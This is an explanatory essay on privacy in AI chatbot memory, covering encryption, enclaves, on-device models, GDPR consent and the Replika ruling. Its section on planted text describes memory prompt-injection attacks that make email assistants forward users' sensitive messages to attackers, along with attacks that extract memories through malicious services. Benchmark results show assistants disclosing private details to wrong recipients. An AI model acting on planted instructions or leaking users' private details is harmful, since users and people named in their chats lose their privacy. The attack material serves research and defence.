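*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a blog post about an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that the promises of confidential computing are poorly founded, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. It also argues that AI in a private chat should run on the user's own device.

The disagreement depends on what the enclave replaces. In a WhatsApp chat, it replaces a system in which the company could read nothing, so it adds a risk. It also exposes the other person in the chat, who may not have agreed to it. With most chatbots, the provider can already read everything, so an enclave would stop most of the people who can now see Lena's profile from seeing it. The attacks above make this protection imperfect, but not worse than what she has now. EFF's argument is strong for messaging but much weaker against an encrypted chatbot memory, except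 for entry 2, where her husband is in the position of the other person in the chat.

### Running the model on the user's device

If the model runs on Lena's own device, no provider needs to see the profile. The main obstacle is the model's size. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters takes about 2 gigabytes, which a good phone can hold. Kimi K2, a large open model with about a trillion parameters, would take about 500 gigabytes.

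*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models of different sizes find and classify the private details in conversations, scoring them out of 100. On a test full of such details, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78, an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters scored 59, and one with 0.6 billion scored 26. On conversations with a more typical number of private details, the 4-billion model matched Gemini at about 86, but the smallest scored only 9. After training for this one task, even the smallest scored 85 on the first test and 93 on the second. Small models can therefore be very good at a narrow job, but planning a debt repayment or drafting a difficult letter takes much broader ability.

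Local processing also takes up the device's computing power and drains its battery. jer and extro recommend their paid service for people with an older laptop, a computer they need for other work, or a battery that has to last all day.

A phone that holds the whole profile becomes a more attractive target for attackers. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes Google's response, an enclave on the phone for assistants that connect information from emails, messages and calendars. The enclave runs the sensitive AI work in a protected virtual machine, separate from the phone's operating system. It is meant to keep personal data isolated even if an attacker takes over the operating system.

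### Replacing sensitive values with placeholders

MemPrivacy is a method for using a cloud model without giving it the sensitive details. A small model on the user's device finds the private details in each message and replaces them with labelled placeholders. The device keeps the list of what each placeholder stands for. If Lena writes "My ulcerative colitis is worse, email Dr Weber", the cloud might receive "My ILLNESS_1 is worse, email NAME_1". The cloud model writes its notes and its answer with the placeholders, and the device puts the real words back before Lena reads the answer.

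The method sorts information into four levels. The lowest covers general tastes and habits, which it never hides. The second covers details that identify a person, such as names and addresses. The third covers details that could cause serious harm, including medical and financial records, and the highest covers passwords and other secrets that a thief could use immediately. Users can choose how many of the top three levels to hide.

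Chen and colleagues tested this on conversations they had generated with AI for invented users, half in Chinese and half in English. They connected three existing memory systems to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hid all three upper levels, and asked 615 questions about 40 of the users. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Blanked out" means the software replaced each private value with asterisks and never restored it, and "unlabelled" means the placeholder did not show what kind of information it replaced.

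| Memory system | No protection | Blanked out | Unlabelled placeholders | MemPrivacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangMem | 65.4% | 38.7% | 58.7% | 64.1% |
| Mem0 | 68.6% | 26.8% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Memobase | 38.6% | 21.6% | 33.9% | 37.9% |

MemPrivacy lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points across this test and a second set of conversations. The labels help, since a model can do more with "ILLNESS_1" than with "MASK_1". The quality of the detector matters even more. With GPT-5.2 finding the private details, accuracy with Mem0 fell to 32.2%.

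The privacy result is less certain. The team defined the risk as the chance that an attacker recovers at least one private detail, but it ran no attacks and used the detector's accuracy as a substitute. The best version had 87% recall on the team's own test, which gave partial credit, so it completely missed at most 13% of the details. The test users had about 749 private details each, so up to 96 per user could have reached the cloud. Real users would mention far fewer, but one missed diagnosis is enough to compromise someone's privacy. Processing took from under half a second to about two seconds per message on a data-centre processor, and would probably take longer on a phone.

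The accuracy figures may not reflect a limit of placeholders that matters for Lena's recipes. The test mainly measures whether the system can recall and combine what a user said, and placeholders work well for that. But to write a recipe for someone with ILLNESS_1, the model has to know the illness. The method would leave "avoids seeds, raw vegetables and alcohol" readable because it counts as a matter of taste, so the recipes might still be fine, but a model that sees that list could make a fair guess at the diagnosis. Placeholders would also do little about entry 6 ("probably depressed"), which the software inferred from when she sent messages and the mood of her drafts.

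*What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related system, SP-Mem, which controls when an assistant may use an exact value. It keeps vaguer versions of private facts in a searchable memory, such as a range instead of a sum of money, and the exact values in a separate store. When a question arrives, the system checks whether the task needs an exact value and, if so, asks the user for permission. For example, the assistant would not mention Lena's debt when suggesting dinner, but could include it on a form for her bank if she agreed.

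This is a sensible way to handle irrelevant notes, and it comes close to following contextual integrity. It does less to keep private details from the provider. In the experiments, GPT-5.2 built the memories from the users' conversations, so a cloud model processed the private details before the system separated them.

### Computing on encrypted data

In principle, a server can compute on data it never decrypts. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers, and the owner of the key decrypts the result to get the right answer. Multi-party computation splits the data among several companies so that none of them can read it alone.

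Suppose Lena wants the total of two debts, 9,000 and 1,500 euros, without telling anyone either number. Her phone splits 9,000 into 31,400 and −22,400, and 1,500 into 800 and 700. Company A gets 31,400 and 800, and company B gets −22,400 and 700. A adds its numbers to get 32,200, B gets −21,700, and her phone adds the two results to get 10,500. Neither company learns either debt, provided the splits are random and the companies don't share their numbers with each other.

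Multiplication is harder. If a secret x is split into a and b, and a secret y into c and d, then

xy = (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd

Company A holds a and c, and company B holds b and d, so neither can compute a × d or b × c alone. They have to exchange masked messages for every such product, and a language model needs an enormous number of these products.

Anderson and colleagues report that these techniques can handle simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature, but that any modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation. They say homomorphic encryption is many orders of magnitude less efficient than AI requires. Even a 10,000-fold slowdown would turn a two-second answer into one that takes five and a half hours. They conclude that, for the foreseeable future, models will have to work on readable data and users will have to trust whoever made the hardware.

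## What encryption leaves exposed

Suppose Google finishes its encrypted memory and Lena's six entries move into a database that only her phone and tablet can unlock. She might conclude that her profile is private. Safeguards seem to reassure people. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites a study by Tran and colleagues in which 300 ChatGPT users judged whether various flows of information were appropriate. Procedural safeguards such as anonymization affected their judgments more than the recipient's trustworthiness did.

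Both premises of Lena's argument could be nearly true and its conclusion still false. The argument also assumes that information leaves a profile only when an outsider unlocks it.

### The profile is encrypted

Encryption hides the content of Lena's messages, but a provider that cannot read them may still see when her account connects, how often, and roughly how much text it sends. The software based entry 6 ("probably depressed") partly on her sending messages at three in the morning, so the provider could make part of the same inference without decrypting anything.

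A better key arrangement would not hide these times, but a relay like the one in Google's system can separate them from her name. Meta's Incognito Chat also uses a relay. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, the law professors Theodore Christakis and Peter Swire note that the protection depends on Meta and the relay company not pooling their records. A relay would also be harder to combine with memory, because to fetch the right database the server must at least recognise that the same person has come back.

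Lena also needs a way to confirm that the encryption works as described. Meta relies on public logs for this. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the logs in May and found that 30 had never moved past their starting point and the other 10 were not set up. The outside check may therefore not have been working, though this does not show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

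### Only the user has the key

In practice, anyone who can impersonate Lena has her key. Protecting the key with her passkey helps most against a thief who takes over her account remotely, because resetting her password does not give the thief her passkey.

The same passkey gives Lena little protection from someone who has her phone. A passkey prompt usually accepts the phone's PIN, so if her husband remembers the PIN from when they lived together, he can approve the prompt. Police who seize the phone while it is unlocked don't need the PIN. An assistant with memory would answer her husband's questions about her as readily as it answers her own. Storing less would help more than using a different key. According to TechRepublic, an Incognito Chat session ends when the user closes the app or locks the phone, so he would find nothing there.

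*MemArena* (2026), a test of memory assistants that run on the user's own device, similarly concludes from earlier research that the model has to know who is asking, whose information is at stake and which ways of sharing it are appropriate. An encryption key cannot supply this knowledge because it works the same way for whoever uses it.

Lena may also make readable copies herself, such as a screenshot of a recipe plan or a paragraph about her illness pasted into an email. The profile's encryption does not protect these copies.

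### So it is private

The assistant has to read the profile to use it, and no key controls what it then repeats.

*HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) measures how readily assistants bring up sensitive history that nobody asked about. It contains 2,400 harmless requests written for ten fictional people, each paired with a history that includes one marked sensitive disclosure a good answer doesn't need. In one case, the user wants a quiet Saturday that helps them "feel like myself again", and the history mentions painting, biking and a gender transition. An assistant that suggests sketching uses this history well, but one that recommends reconnecting with the LGBTQ community treats an everyday phrase as a reason to bring up the person's identity.

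Four models answered every request without memory, with the history itself, and with notes from three memory systems, producing 48,000 answers. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 0 (no unrequested use of the history) to 100. In an extra run, the team added one sentence urging restraint to the instructions for Mem0, one of the memory systems.

| Model | No memory | History itself | Three memory systems | Mem0 with the added sentence |
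| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 11.2 | 8.9 to 26.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 70.9 | 51.3 to 72.0 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.1 | 83.0 | 57.4 to 79.5 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 | 82.2 | 69.7 to 81.4 | 0.1 |

These are average scores for how much of the history an answer used, so 71 does not mean that 71% of answers misused it. The requests were designed to tempt the models, so the scores are a poor guide to how often this happens in daily use. Still, a second judge from another company agreed on the direction of every comparison, and the gap between GPT-5.4-mini and the other three is too large to be a scoring accident. The scoring rule is deliberately conservative, and some users would welcome the reminder about the community.

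The three memory systems passed the marked disclosure to the model in only 23% to 30% of cases, but the scores were about the same when they left it out, probably because other sensitive entries and summaries remained. Even if Lena deleted entry 1, the assistant could still mention her bowel because of a session summary.

In a separate experiment, adding a general invitation to use earlier context increased the models' use of the disclosure by 27 to 41 points. The models also tended to bring in more than the request called for, and their answers were no more helpful.

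### Messages to other people

In *HUSH-Bench*, only the user sees the answer. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested the riskier case where the assistant writes to someone else. They invented ten people with about 147 personal details each, then had eight models write messages for about 46 situations per person, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease.

The team had GPT-5 decide which details belonged in which message while playing three kinds of people, with strong, moderate and little concern for privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. Requiring agreement limits the test to fairly clear violations. Using GPT-5 for the labels may also favor it, since it was one of the models tested. Another model then checked which details appeared in the messages, counting only those given in full and not hints.

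The main, worst-case measure counts a detail as leaked if it reached a wrong recipient even once, over all the situations and five attempts at each. On this measure, GPT-5 leaked 25% of the details, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked 44% and the open model Qwen-3 32B leaked 69%. GPT-4o leaked the fewest, 15%, but included only 44% of the details its messages needed, against 57% for GPT-5. Few people would send the same message five times. With one attempt at each of 40 tasks, GPT-5 leaked 9.6%, and for a single task it leaked 0.1%.

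The increase is mostly a matter of chance adding up. If a detail has probability p of slipping into a message, the probability that it slips into at least one of n such messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of Lena's job applications has a 1% chance of mentioning her colitis, then after a hundred applications there is a 63% chance that at least one employer has read about it.

GPT-5 usually chose information on the right subject but misjudged which details to include. When writing to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the financial facts the office needed and 14% of those it should have left out. The study's worst examples include a message to a human resources department that gave the court case number of a divorce, and a message to a landlord that mentioned a suspended nursing licence.

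Newer models have replaced all eight, and the instructions nudged the eight towards sharing by asking for a complete message and telling them to take the memories into account. Lena could also delete a stray sentence from a draft before sending it, but not if the assistant sent the message by itself, as Gemini did in the *FORGETMENOT* email test. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues found a similar problem in simulated office work, where assistants that retrieve internal documents had violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9%.

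Results from the two memory tests seem to conflict on whether instructions help. A one-sentence instruction nearly eliminated the problem in *HUSH-Bench*, but Mireshghallah and colleagues tried prompts with different degrees of caution on GPT-5 and found that those that reduced leaks also made it leave out needed information. The difference is probably in the tasks. No request in *HUSH-Bench* needed the sensitive history, so a model that ignored its memory completely would get a perfect score. A loan application for Lena needs to include her debt but not her illness, so general restraint cannot produce a good one. Letting a model reason before it answers is more promising. In a comparison of two Qwen models, it reduced leaks with almost no loss of needed information.

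The way companies train assistants to be useful may be part of the cause. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training for helpfulness made a model worse at telling when a remembered detail belonged in a message. Such a model might, for instance, mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

These exposures don't depend on who holds the key. If Lena's assistant put entry 1 in an email to a recruiter, it would be using a profile she had unlocked and sending the email with her authority.

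### Planted text and connected services

The leaks above happen without an attacker. An attacker can also cause them through prompt injection, which means planting text in material an assistant reads so that the assistant treats the text as an instruction. If the assistant has memory, the planted text can persist after the conversation ends.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on the memory of a simulated email assistant. The assistant reads a hostile email and saves something from it as a memory. When the user later mentions money, health, tax, a legal matter or identity documents, the assistant forwards the user's message to the attacker. An attempt counted as a success only if all the personal information in the message leaked. Without defences, the best attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 85% against GPT-5-mini,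 even when 100 ordinary sessions separated the hostile email from the user's message. These are upper limits, because the researchers assumed an attacker who knows how the assistant works and can rehearse on a copy. Others have shown similar attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini, though the companies have tended to patch them quickly.

The attack needs an assistant that has a lasting memory, reads material from outside and can send data out. Lena's assistant may do all three if she links her email. The four defences that Das and colleagues tried cut the attack's success rate to between 0% and 5% in most set-ups, and the strictest cut it to zero in all of them. The defences also made assistants less useful, by an amount that depended heavily on the task and was sometimes prohibitive. An assistant that only suggests recipes might lose nothing under the strictest defence, but one that runs Lena's job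 hunt has to read strangers' emails, remember them and reply, so it could lose much of its usefulness.

It seems easier to stop an assistant from acting on planted text than from saving it. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), the assistant saved the planted note in all 2,520 attack runs, and none of the defences tested prevented this. One reason is that the note resembled the kind of material the assistant was instructed to keep.

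Other attacks target the stored memories. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025), an attack using 30 questions extracted 50 of the 200 private records stored by one agent, and 26 from another agent. Services now commonly tie each memory to one user, which stops other users from retrieving it just by asking. A separate encryption key for each user would enforce that separation more strictly.

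*Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes a way around it. Assistants routinely include remembered details in their requests to connected services, so a malicious service can collect them without opening anyone's memory. The attack recovered 80% of the stored records with unlimited attempts and 47% with 20. Lena's key would not help against this attack or the email one, because her own assistant would be sending the data. An enclave would not help much either, because planted text leaves the server's software unchanged and the fingerprint her phone checks would still match.

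Rules about what information may be sent out are more useful here, such as asking Lena before including an exact value in an outgoing message. This only works if she reads the question, and someone who sees thirty a day will probably stop reading them.

### People in the profile who hold no key

Entry 2 mentions Lena's husband, and the underlying chats may contain everything she has pasted from his letters. Without his having done anything, encryption protects him from some of the same people it protects her from, such as a thief at the data centre or a curious employee.

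But he depends entirely on Lena's precautions. If she reuses a password or links a dishonest service, the attacker learns about him too, and he may never find out. A better key arrangement is slightly worse for him in one respect, because a provider that cannot read the profile also cannot search it for his name if he asks. Meta's planned Side Chat raises the same problem during a conversation, because an assistant that only one person called on uses the other person's messages.

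No arrangement of encryption keys fixes this. The assistant could be more careful with such notes, for example by noting that Lena lives apart from someone without recording what he wrote. Good judgment by the model would protect him better than cryptography, but the tests above suggest that models do not yet have enough of it.

### Chats that nobody can review

Some people worry instead that encryption hides too much. A company that cannot read a conversation cannot notice that the user is planning violence, making abuse material or thinking about suicide.

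NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and who later died. Safety advocates see cases like hers as the strongest reason to let someone at the company read conversations. Threats to other people are another reason. According to Christakis and Swire, OpenAI has referred some users to the authorities, and has faced criticism and lawsuits for making no referral before the Tumbler Ridge attack in Canada in February 2026.

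The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British body that works to remove child sexual abuse material, has argued for years that encryption hides abuse. When Meta began encrypting Messenger, IWF (2023) called the decision "catastrophic" because Meta's tools for detecting known abuse images would stop working. Responding to a consultation on protecting under-16s, IWF (2026) warned that offenders were exploiting some online features to create and share abuse material. The consultation's examples of risky features included AI chatbots.

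Privacy advocates reply that reading everyone's conversations to find a few is a serious intrusion. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that people now ask AI systems meaningful questions about their lives and that "it doesn't always feel like you should have to share" the information with the companies behind them, Good Morning America reported. Cathcart was promoting a product, but his point holds regardless. Christakis and Swire treat the dispute as a question of proportionality. They doubt that investigators lack as much evidence as they claim, since location records, device data and ordinary cloud backups have given them more material than ever. Other governments and criminals could also exploit a built-in way to read chats.

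Access to chats does not guarantee help, either. OpenAI could read ChatGPT conversations while Rottenberg was using it. According to the summary of the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the team is small and cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. That weakens the case for keeping chats readable as things stand, though an advocate could fairly answer that the company should hire more people.

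Encrypting a chatbot also differs from encrypting messages between friends. WhatsApp carries messages that two people write to each other, while a chatbot company that uses an enclave produces replies it cannot inspect. This makes it harder to call the company a mere carrier. It also changes what a victim can prove, because many lawsuits depend on what the provider knew, and a provider that cannot read chats knows very little. Christakis and Swire expect plaintiffs to argue instead that the company should have known, which would shift attention to how it designed its safety rules.

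The compromise is to run the checks inside the enclave. In Meta's system, the model is trained to refuse some requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen both the request and the reply for harmful text. If a user mentions self-harm, the model is supposed to point to expert help. The system temporarily blocks users who keep trying to get around the rules. Meta's staff see none of this unless the user reports a conversation.

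Automatic checks still miss ambiguous requests, harmful requests posed as fiction, and manipulation that builds up over many turns. They miss these in readable chats too, but there a person may catch some of them later. Incognito Chat also starts afresh each time, so a check would cover one bad night but not the forty before it. Encrypted memory could let the check cover a longer history without showing it to staff. For Lena, this might reveal a slow decline, but it would also expose entry 6 to the check, which might treat that guess as a diagnosis.

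How much protection the middle course gives up depends on who is in danger. For a user at risk, the most immediate protection is the assistant's reply, which can work inside an enclave. The user loses the chance that a person will follow up, but the value of that depends on the team doing it. The loss is greater when the user is a danger to others. A refusal inside the enclave stops the chatbot from helping, but nobody learns who asked, and that user will not press the report button.

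Meta itself has not taken a consistent approach to private chats. Five days before it announced Incognito Chat, it ended optional end-to-end encryption for direct messages on Instagram. Meta said few people had used the option, while some outside observers pointed to pressure from police and child-safety groups.

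## Consent to being remembered

Lena asked for recipes, and the software recorded her illness in a long-term profile. Encrypting that profile doesn't justify creating it. In the EU, a company needs a legal ground to create one, and the ground most people think of is consent. Whether Lena consented depends on what counts as agreeing.

### What counts as consent

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes, expressed through a statement or a clear action. The person can later withdraw it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, explains each of these requirements with examples in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020).

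A person consents freely only if she can refuse, or change her mind later, without losing out. In one of the EDPB's examples, a photo-editing app works only for users who share their location for advertising, so their consent is invalid because photo editing does not require this. Losing an extra is acceptable, though, as when a shopper withdraws her consent to tailored discounts and goes back to general ones.

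Consent is specific only if the person can say yes or no to each purpose separately and each purpose is clearly defined. The EDPB repeats an earlier opinion that "improving users' experience", without more detail, is usually too vague.

For consent to be informed, the user must know at least who the company is, what type of data it will use, each purpose it will use the data for, and that she can withdraw her consent. For consent to be unambiguous, she must do something that shows agreement. Pre-ticked boxes, silence and continued use of the service do not count.

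Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The EDPB faults a festival whose customers can agree to marketing with one click but must phone a call centre during office hours to stop it.

Article 7 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires the company to be able to show that the person consented. The European Data Protection Board interprets the regulation as also requiring the company to ask before it starts using the data.

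### Terms of service and the other legal grounds

Lena accepted the terms of service when she opened her account. This formed a contract but did not give the company consent to use her data, because a company cannot obtain consent through the same click that accepts its general terms.

The company may not need her consent, however. The GDPR has six legal grounds, and the main alternatives for a chatbot are contract and legitimate interests. (The others are legal obligations, someone's vital interests and public tasks.)

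The contract ground covers whatever the company must do with a person's data to deliver what she signed up for. The EDPB interprets this strictly, with examples such as using a customer's address to deliver a parcel. Reading Lena's message to answer it clearly qualifies. Keeping a note about it for eight months is harder to justify, since the assistant could have answered that evening's question without one. A provider could reply that it sells an assistant that remembers, so memory is part of the service. This argument is fairly good for a companion app, whose users expect the character to know them, but weaker for a general assistant that works well with memory off.

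Legitimate interests are the company's own aims, such as improving its product, as long as the person's rights do not outweigh them. The company does not need her consent, though she can object.

A company has to choose its legal basis in advance and tell people which one it is using. If it relied on consent and the consent is invalid, the EDPB does not let it switch to legitimate interests afterwards. This matters for Google, which relies on consent for Gemini's memory in the EU even though the feature is on by default there. Users who only found the feature already on have not consented under the GDPR. Google may have asked them in some other way, but it would have to be able to prove that it did.

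The rule for special category data, such as health data, is stricter. A company may process it only if one of a short list of exceptions applies, and the list includes neither the need to perform a contract nor the company's legitimate interests. For a commercial chatbot, the realistic exception is explicit consent, meaning the person expressly states her agreement, for example by ticking "yes" beside a sentence that begins "I consent".

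One of the EDPB's examples is close to Lena's situation. A company makes sports goggles to order, and short-sighted customers enter their own prescriptions. The company cannot make the goggles without the prescriptions, and the customers obviously want the company to have them, but it still needs their explicit consent.

### Lena's recipe request

Suppose Lena typed "What can I cook this week with ulcerative colitis?" and the software saved entry 1.

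Her message was deliberate, but she was asking for recipes. The EDPB requires an action that people can tell apart from ordinary use of the service, and her message looks exactly like ordinary use. If she had typed "remember that I can't eat seeds", she would have come much closer to consent, though only to a note about the seeds. Users had asked for only about 4% of the notes that Dash and colleagues studied.

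It is also doubtful that a user's consent is specific. A single memory setting covers what she says about her dinner, her debt and her marriage, and applies all of it to every later conversation. The provider might answer that all of this serves one purpose, personalization. That purpose is only slightly more definite than "improving users' experience", and regulators could reasonably disagree about whether it is specific enough.

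She was not properly informed either, at least about entry 6. Users who are told that the assistant remembers what they tell it would not expect it to use the hour of their messages to guess whether they are depressed.

Lena's consent is strongest on free choice, because she can switch memory off and still use the assistant. Its recipes then become more general, much as the shopper loses tailored discounts.

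Revoking consent is harder than giving it. If memory was on from the start, the user agreed without clicking anything. To withdraw completely, she may have to make several separate deletions, which may not take effect immediately.

Even if all these parts were in order, her consent would not be explicit. Unless the company had separately asked her about health data, it probably had no valid ground for storing the diagnosis. Claude's current default is to save no health notes unless the user opts in, which comes much closer to what the law requires.

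### What users understand about memory

A person can give informed consent only if she has a roughly correct idea of what the software does. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examines users' understanding through interviews with 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes.

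Some participants thought memory lasted only within a single chat, and others thought their conversations went into the model's training data. A third group described software that selects or summarises what to keep, which is roughly right. Many admitted that they did not know how memory worked. Someone who wrongly believes that closing the window wipes the memory may say more than she otherwise would. One participant had switched memory on and never opened the page that lists the saved notes.

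Several people wanted to decide what the assistant stored, and some of them wanted to approve each note after the software wrote it. They also wanted to see and delete what the assistant had inferred about them. One compared such inferences to "running naked".

The study is small, and the participants were young and well educated, so it cannot show how common each belief is. Some participants, including one who worked in AI research, had hardly used the feature, and their confusion may partly be due to how new it was.

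Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed a larger group for *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), recruiting 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. They did not mention privacy when recruiting, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. Participants reported what they had done to protect their privacy, then looked at mock-up settings screens and explained what each option would do.

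| Finding | Share of the 211 |
| --- | --- |
| Had read the chatbot's privacy policy or terms | 24% |
| Knew they could opt out of training | 29% |
| Had opted out | 7% |
| Thought opting out also removes what the model has already learned from them | 36% |

Almost half also expected that deleting their chats would remove the learned patterns from the model within a few days. Those patterns normally stay, so the decision these people thought they could undo is mostly permanent.

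Many of the other 93% may have been content with the default, since about three quarters of the participants were only slightly worried, or not worried at all, about companies training on their chats. But some may have been unworried because they mistakenly believed they could reverse it later. The survey also relied on self-reports and asked about training, not memory. Misunderstandings about memory might be less common, because users can see it at work, or more common, because there are several kinds of memory.

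More diligent users would not necessarily have done better. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most in their May 2025 versions. The team sorted the contents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second member checked each document.

They concluded that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. Nearly every company's main privacy policy omitted practices that appeared only in separate notices or help pages, and OpenAI's rules were spread over six documents. Only Microsoft's policy linked to an explanation of how its chatbot's personalization worked, and a user could have read any of the other five main policies in full without learning what the memory did.

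The review covers companies' written statements rather than their practices, and parts of it conflict. According to the text, Google gave no clear way to opt out of training, but according to the summary table, it did. The finding for Amazon rests on a notice in the chatbot's interface, because the company's written policies did not address the subject. Several companies have since changed their policies and memory features. Even so, if specialists studying the documents had trouble piecing the rules together, ordinary users are unlikely to manage it.

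### When the purpose changes

Companies often find new uses for data they already have. In another of the EDPB's examples, a cable network has its subscribers' consent to suggest films based on what they watch. If it later wants to let other companies use the same viewing habits to target adverts, it needs new consent.

Chatbot memory is moving in the same direction. OpenAI and Microsoft can already use it to tailor some users' adverts. OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, which helps keep users' information secret but does not affect the need for consent. The film subscribers would also need to agree again if the network picked the adverts itself, because the purpose would still be new. Using Lena's colitis to choose an advert would require her explicit consent.

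It is also unclear what users would be agreeing to if they accepted adverts. In *A view from DC*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan points out that limits on only a chatbot's "inputs" and "outputs" may miss much of the processing between them. Software can search stored data, add it to a question and log the result. A model bill from the Consumer Federation of America raises the use of a chatbot's inferences for advertising as a separate issue. Someone who agrees to adverts based on "your chats" may be thinking of her recipes and not realise that entry 6 could be used too.

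Training is another purpose, and ChatGPT has a separate switch for it, which is on by default. King and colleagues see the switch's label, "Improve the model for everyone", as an attempt to make users feel guilty about refusing. Google bundles training with saving chats, which Gemini's memory needs. If Google relied on consent for both training and memory, it would have to offer a separate choice for each. It relies on other legal grounds for most uses of the chats, which avoids the problem for ordinary data but not for health data.

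Apple's approach fits the consent rules better. Starting with iOS 27, it is asking users to opt in to training on their Siri data, according to AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026). Anthropic also asked its existing users to choose when it began training on consumer chats in 2025, although King and colleagues classify the result as training by default with an opt-out.

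The EDPB considers consent no longer valid if the processing changes considerably, so a company can need new consent even when it adds no new purpose. A user who agreed to ChatGPT's original list of notes has not obviously agreed to notes that the software builds in the background, even though both are meant to personalize answers.

### The husband and other people who never agreed

Lena can agree to a note about herself, but entry 2 is also about her husband, and only he can consent to the use of his data. But asking him would reveal that she discusses their marriage with a chatbot.

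The provider therefore needs another legal ground for processing his data. Legitimate interests can probably cover the fact that the two live apart, but not special category data. If Lena pastes in a letter in which he mentions treatment for alcoholism, the provider has health data about a man who has not consented, and it is not obvious which exception would permit that.

The GDPR lets people use data for purely personal purposes, so Lena may write whatever she likes about her husband in a diary. This exemption does not cover a company that provides the means of storing what she writes. The company should normally inform people whose data it got from someone else, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A service with hundreds of millions of users has a strong claim to that exception, so in practice it will not tell her husband that it holds data about him.

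### Minors

Under the GDPR's introductory text, children's data calls for special protection when it is used to create "personality or user profiles". If a service is offered directly to children and relies on consent, a child can consent alone from the age of 16, or from a lower age of at least 13 if national law sets one. For younger children, a parent has to consent or authorise the child's consent. King and colleagues write that children cannot legally consent to training on their data, but in Europe a 16-year-old can.

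Parental consent is poorly suited to long-term memory. A parent may agree to let an assistant remember a twelve-year-old, but the child supplies the contents, which may include things she would never tell that parent. Once she is old enough to consent for herself, the parent's consent remains valid unless she withdraws it, and the company must tell her that she can.

Companies' practices for minors differed widely in 2025. Anthropic did not accept users under 18, though it did not require users to verify their age. Microsoft accepted teenagers but did not train on their chats. Google trained on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in, and had begun to open Gemini to younger children.

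### The Replika decision

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, dealt with several of these problems in one case. It concerned Replika, a companion app from the American developer Luka that lets users create a virtual friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) it fined the company 5 million euros.

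The Garante assessed Luka's service as it stood on 2 February 2023. The privacy policy mentioned contract and consent but did not connect either to a particular use of the data, and it gave no legal basis for developing the model. The policy was available only in English. It also stated that people consented to the transfer of their data to the United States by using the service, but the EDPB does not accept continued use as consent.

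Luka stated that Replika was for adults, but sign-up required only a name, an email address and a gender. The Garante found nothing that would block users who explicitly said they were minors. Luka maintained that its mobile app already had an age check at that time. It later added one to every registration page, along with a 24-hour wait to stop rejected children from immediately trying another birth date. In May 2025, the Garante announced that the checks were still deficient in several respects. Luka had appealed by then.

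Luka argued in its defence that users who spontaneously share sensitive data while chatting thereby give explicit consent. By that reasoning, Lena explicitly consented to entry 1 just by mentioning her illness. The goggles example counts against this, since those customers also volunteer their prescriptions. Telling someone a fact is also different from agreeing to what they will do with it.

The Garante fined Luka for failing to identify its legal grounds for processing data, informing users poorly and protecting minors inadequately, but it left the question of whether those grounds were lawful to a separate proceeding. Its urgent order in 2023 had cited Article 9 of the GDPR, which covers special category data. The EDPB's summary of the decision does not list Article 9 among the articles infringed, nor Article 7, on the conditions for consent, nor Article 8, on children's consent.

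### Whether encryption makes consent unnecessary

A defender of encrypted memory could argue that the company doesn't need Lena's consent if she alone has the key. The company then stores only data it cannot read, and its role is like that of a shop that sells her a diary with a lock, which doesn't require her consent either.

The comparison works well when a model on Lena's own phone writes notes that never leave it. No company is using her data, so a company has little to ask her consent for. She would still want to know that the software guesses at her mood, but telling her is mostly a matter of good design.

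The diary comparison works less well when a company's servers process the notes, even inside an enclave. Lena chooses what goes into her diary, but the assistant's software selects, infers and reuses information according to the provider's rules. Encryption does a lot for security, but very little to meet the GDPR's separate requirements to have a legal ground, keep to the stated purpose and collect no more than necessary.

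For example, software in an enclave could read entry 1, choose an advert for a bowel medicine and show it to Lena without anyone at the company learning about her illness. The encryption would have worked, but the company would still have used her diagnosis for a purpose she never accepted.

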